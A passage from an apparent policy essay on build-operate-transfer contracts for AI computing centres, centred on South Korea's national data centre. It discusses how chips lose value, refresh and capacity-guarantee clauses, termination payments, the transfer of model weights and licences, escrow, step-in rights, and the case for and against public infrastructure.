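A longer chip life always lowers the yearly cost, from 200 million dollars for three-year chips to 100 million for six-year chips, but it does not always raise the value of what the state receives. In year 12 the six-year chips are worthless and the five-year chips are not, because the operator bought its last set of five-year chips more recently. If a state negotiates only the length of the contract, the value it receives therefore depends partly on where the handover happens to fall in the replacement cycle.

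The higher values in the table also assume, optimistically, that the operator will replace its chips on schedule. With five-year chips and a 12-year term, it would have to spend 600 million dollars in year 10 on chips that it must give to the state two years later, when they are still worth 360 million. Unless the contract requires this purchase, the operator will probably run the old set for seven years. The state would then receive the building, worth 208 million, and worn-out chips.

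Assuming that a chip loses value evenly over time is generous, since an old chip has to compete with faster ones at the same price. Samsung SDS plans to start renting out Nvidia's B300 at the end of 2026 and its successor, Vera Rubin, in March 2027. A buyer in the spring of 2027 will pay less for time on a B300 than the machine's age alone would suggest.

### Clauses for the chips and the money

Under UNCITRAL's 2019 model legislative provisions on public-private partnerships, the contract sorts the project's assets into those the firm must hand over, those the state may choose to buy and those the firm keeps. The contract should also provide for compensation for the transferred assets, transfer of the technology needed to run the facility, staff training, and support for a reasonable time after the handover. UNCITRAL drafted these provisions for projects of every kind, and they suit a data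 centre's building and power supply with little change.

A state can include a refresh duty in the contract, which obliges the operator to replace the chips on a schedule. The duty should specify an amount of computing and a maximum age rather than a named product, which may be obsolete before the building is finished, as the South Korean ministry seems to have concluded about the B200. If no chip may be more than two years old when a 15-year contract ends, the operator has to buy a new set in year 13, and the state receives 360 million dollars' worth of chips with the building. But the operator knows this from the start and will charge for it, so the state may do better with an option to buy the chips at market value in year 15, if it still wants them.

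A capacity guarantee gives public users a share of the computing time during the contract, and may be worth more than anything the state gets at the end. In the example, 2.04 billion dollars of the 2.2 billion is used up over 15 years. A right to a tenth of the computing would therefore use up 204 million dollars of the operator's assets, not counting electricity and staff, which is more than the 160 million the state receives at the handover.

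Taiwan's scheme is built around a guaranteed public share of the computing. In April 2026 its Ministry of Digital Affairs invited firms to build AI computing centres under build-own-operate terms. The firms keep the facilities, as they do with the European gigafactories. The ministry's *MODA Announces Policies on the “BOO Project for AI Computing Power Centers”* requires them to give government agencies and academic researchers a share of the computing free or at a discount. South Korea's ministry and the company have yet to settle the public share, though they are considering giving priority to government projects and research.

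Kim lists what such a promise needs to be meaningful, including the amount of capacity, the price from which discounts are calculated and a procedure for times when other customers will pay more. A good clause would also specify the chip generation. Otherwise the operator could meet its quota with its oldest machines and sell time on the new ones to other customers.

Termination payments determine who bears the loss if the contract ends early. A formula based on past costs, like the one in the Philippine passport contract, would make the state pay the original price for used chips. A formula based on outstanding loans can be almost as bad. Suppose the operator borrows 850 million of its 1 billion dollar investment for 15 years, repays it evenly and loses the contract after three. It still owes 680 million, but the building and chips are worth only 592 million, so the state would overpay by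 88 million. If the operator had borrowed against the chips for only five years and against the building for 15, it would owe 476 million, which the assets would cover.

This is a reason to be wary of the 15-year loans South Korea first offered, at least for chips. The joint company will also carry a lot of debt, since its shareholders have put in 400 billion won, 16 percent of the 2.5 trillion won cost. If 60 percent of the cost goes on chips that last five years and the rest on a building that lasts 25, the centre will lose 340 billion won in value in the first year. The company therefore has to start repaying its loans almost at once, or its debts will soon exceed its assets. The state, as a minority shareholder, would be paid only after the lenders.

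### Can a state take over a frontier model?

Under a BOT contract for frontier AI, the state would need the model weights, the software around them, some of the data and people who know how to run it all, as well as the building and machines.

Weights are files, so they are easy to move and the developer can keep a copy. But developers are reluctant to hand them over, since anyone who steals a copy gets the product. Weights also become outdated about as fast as chips. A state that received a 2026 model in 2038 would own something of little practical use unless the contract also gave it each new version. The appeals court in the Anthropic case raised the same problem about Claude.

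The licence matters as much as the files. Kim compares the terms of three models from South Korea's programme for home-grown foundation models, all of which let users run and modify the weights on their own machines. SK Telecom's A.X K1 allows almost anything, including redistribution. Upstage's Solar lets others distribute adapted versions if they keep the Solar name. LG's K-EXAONE allows commercial use, but a company needs a separate agreement to supply the model commercially to others. If a state received weights on LG's terms and then hired a new firm to run the service, it might need LG's permission to give that firm the model. A transfer clause should therefore let the state pass the licence on to any later operator.

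For closed models, escrow is the usual compromise. A neutral third party holds the weights, the code that runs them and the instructions, and releases them to the state if a specified event occurs, such as the developer going bankrupt or withdrawing from the contract. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code. For an AI model, the developer would have to update the deposit with every new version, and someone would have to test it periodically on the state's own machines. A frontier developer would probably refuse if its weights are worth far more than the contract. Escrow is more realistic for a smaller model, or for one that the developer has adapted for a single ministry.

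Training data is the hardest part to hand over, because much of it belongs to other people and the developer may have no right to pass it on. A state can reasonably ask for its own records back, along with the examples the developer used to adapt the model to the state's tasks and the tests that measured the result. It could use these to adapt a different model later, which is probably more useful than having a copy of the original training set.

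Software creates a less visible dependence. In South Korea's GPU purchases, the state paid for the machines, but the cloud companies run the accounts, storage, job schedules and security. Kim notes that a start-up may build its product around an operator's databases and tools during the subsidised period and then find it cheaper to stay than to rebuild elsewhere. A contract can reduce this dependence by requiring standard formats, licences that the operator can transfer, and help with migration.

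A state cannot take over staff as it can equipment, but it can require training, a period of joint operation and the right to offer the operator's engineers jobs. UNCITRAL's provisions on training and continued support cover the first two. There may not be enough engineers to hire. Baek Eun-kyung, a professor of AI at Ewha Womans University, told BizHankook that South Korea lacks specialists in the systems behind data centres, because such research takes a long time to yield returns.

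Step-in rights would let the state take over temporarily if the operator failed badly. UNCITRAL's provisions allow this where the contract provides for it, and they also allow the state to agree with lenders on replacing the operator. This could work in a data centre if the state's technicians had the passwords and the licences let someone other than the operator use the software. For frontier AI, a step-in right is of little use without escrow, because if the service is built on a developer's closed model, the state would gain control of a building but the developer could end access to the model.

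### The case for public infrastructure

South Korea's science ministry argues that computing power has become a "core national asset" that supports innovation and growth, according to w.media's *South Korea’s Ministry of Science and ICT plans to launch a National*. Universities and young companies need advanced chips and cannot pay commercial prices for them. The ministry also wants Korean chip makers to be able to test their products at scale, and commercial customers would rarely volunteer for such tests. At the groundbreaking, Bae went further, calling the centre a "token factory" that would help South Korea export AI. This is a weaker reason for public funding, since states do not normally build factories for exporters.

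Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs claims more broadly that AI computing centres are essential to public well-being and so count as major public infrastructure. A project needs only an investment of 300 million Taiwan dollars, excluding land, and the computing capacity of about 220 H100 chips. India requires about eighteen times as many chips before it treats a data centre as infrastructure.

The strongest argument for public infrastructure is probably about access. Private investors build where customers can pay, so if universities matter to a country's AI research, somebody has to pay for their computing. That is a good case for capacity guarantees and subsidies, but a less obvious one for a state-owned building or for treating every large cluster of chips as public infrastructure.

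### The case against

Private lenders are now willing to finance GPUs on a much larger scale than the national centre. *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders* (Choi, 2026) reported on 8 October that Korean financial firms were wary of a 10-billion-dollar expansion of Naver's data centre in Sejong, because they doubted that demand would justify the cost of the chips. By 1 November KB Kookmin Bank had become lead arranger for 12.6 trillion won of AI infrastructure financing, about five times the budget of the national centre. Under the deal, the investment firm Brookfield will buy the GPUs and supply them to Naver Cloud. The Korea Times' *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (2026) describes it as the country's first GPU financing, based on expected long-term revenue from computing. If private lenders can finance GPUs at this scale, the state has less reason to build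 computing capacity for customers who can pay for it.

Subsidised computing can also go to waste. In September 2026 only 5,234 of the 10,104 chips allocated by the South Korean state were in active use, according to ServerNews' *Южная Корея раздала более 10 000 ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). A member of parliament who obtained the figures criticised the waste of public money. Large companies used 81 percent of their chips, start-ups 46 percent and universities 42 percent, so the groups that most needed the subsidy used the smallest share of their chips. The responsible agency had not taken back any batch, although its rules allowed it to.

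Small research teams also complain that they cannot get enough computing, so the figures seem to reflect poor allocation more than a lack of demand. A researcher may need 100 chips for two weeks and none for the next two months, which a fixed allocation handles badly. A shared centre that rents chips by the hour should do better, if the operator has an incentive to keep them in use.

Subsidies also tend to go to the firms that need them least. In late November 2026 the National Growth Fund approved a package of 2.2 trillion won for HMG AI Factory, a Hyundai company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other group companies (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*). A state fund is contributing 216 billion of the 441 billion won of equity, or 49 percent, and another 1 trillion won in loans. The state is thus providing a larger share of the equity for one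 car maker's private cluster than for the national centre that universities are supposed to use.

Kim, the main source on lock-in, describes it at several levels. Users depend on the operator's tools, the operator depends on American chips and software, and the state depends on agreements it has not fully disclosed. Kim objects to spending public money without settling what authority the public keeps afterwards, but does not oppose the centre and thinks either public or private control is defensible.

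Kang Kwang-seok, the councillor who cited the 3 percent figure, warned of unstable power supplies, water shortages, heat and noise around the Haenam site, and asked for public hearings and a close review of the cooling water. Officials answered that they had budgeted for consultation. Residents elsewhere could also ask a judge to stop the work, but classifying a project as infrastructure can remove that option, as the Philippine ban on provisional orders largely does for BOT projects. Governments defend such bans because delay is expensive, which is true of a centre whose chips lose a fifth of their value each year. But a court order that comes after the centre opens is of little use to anyone who objected to building it.
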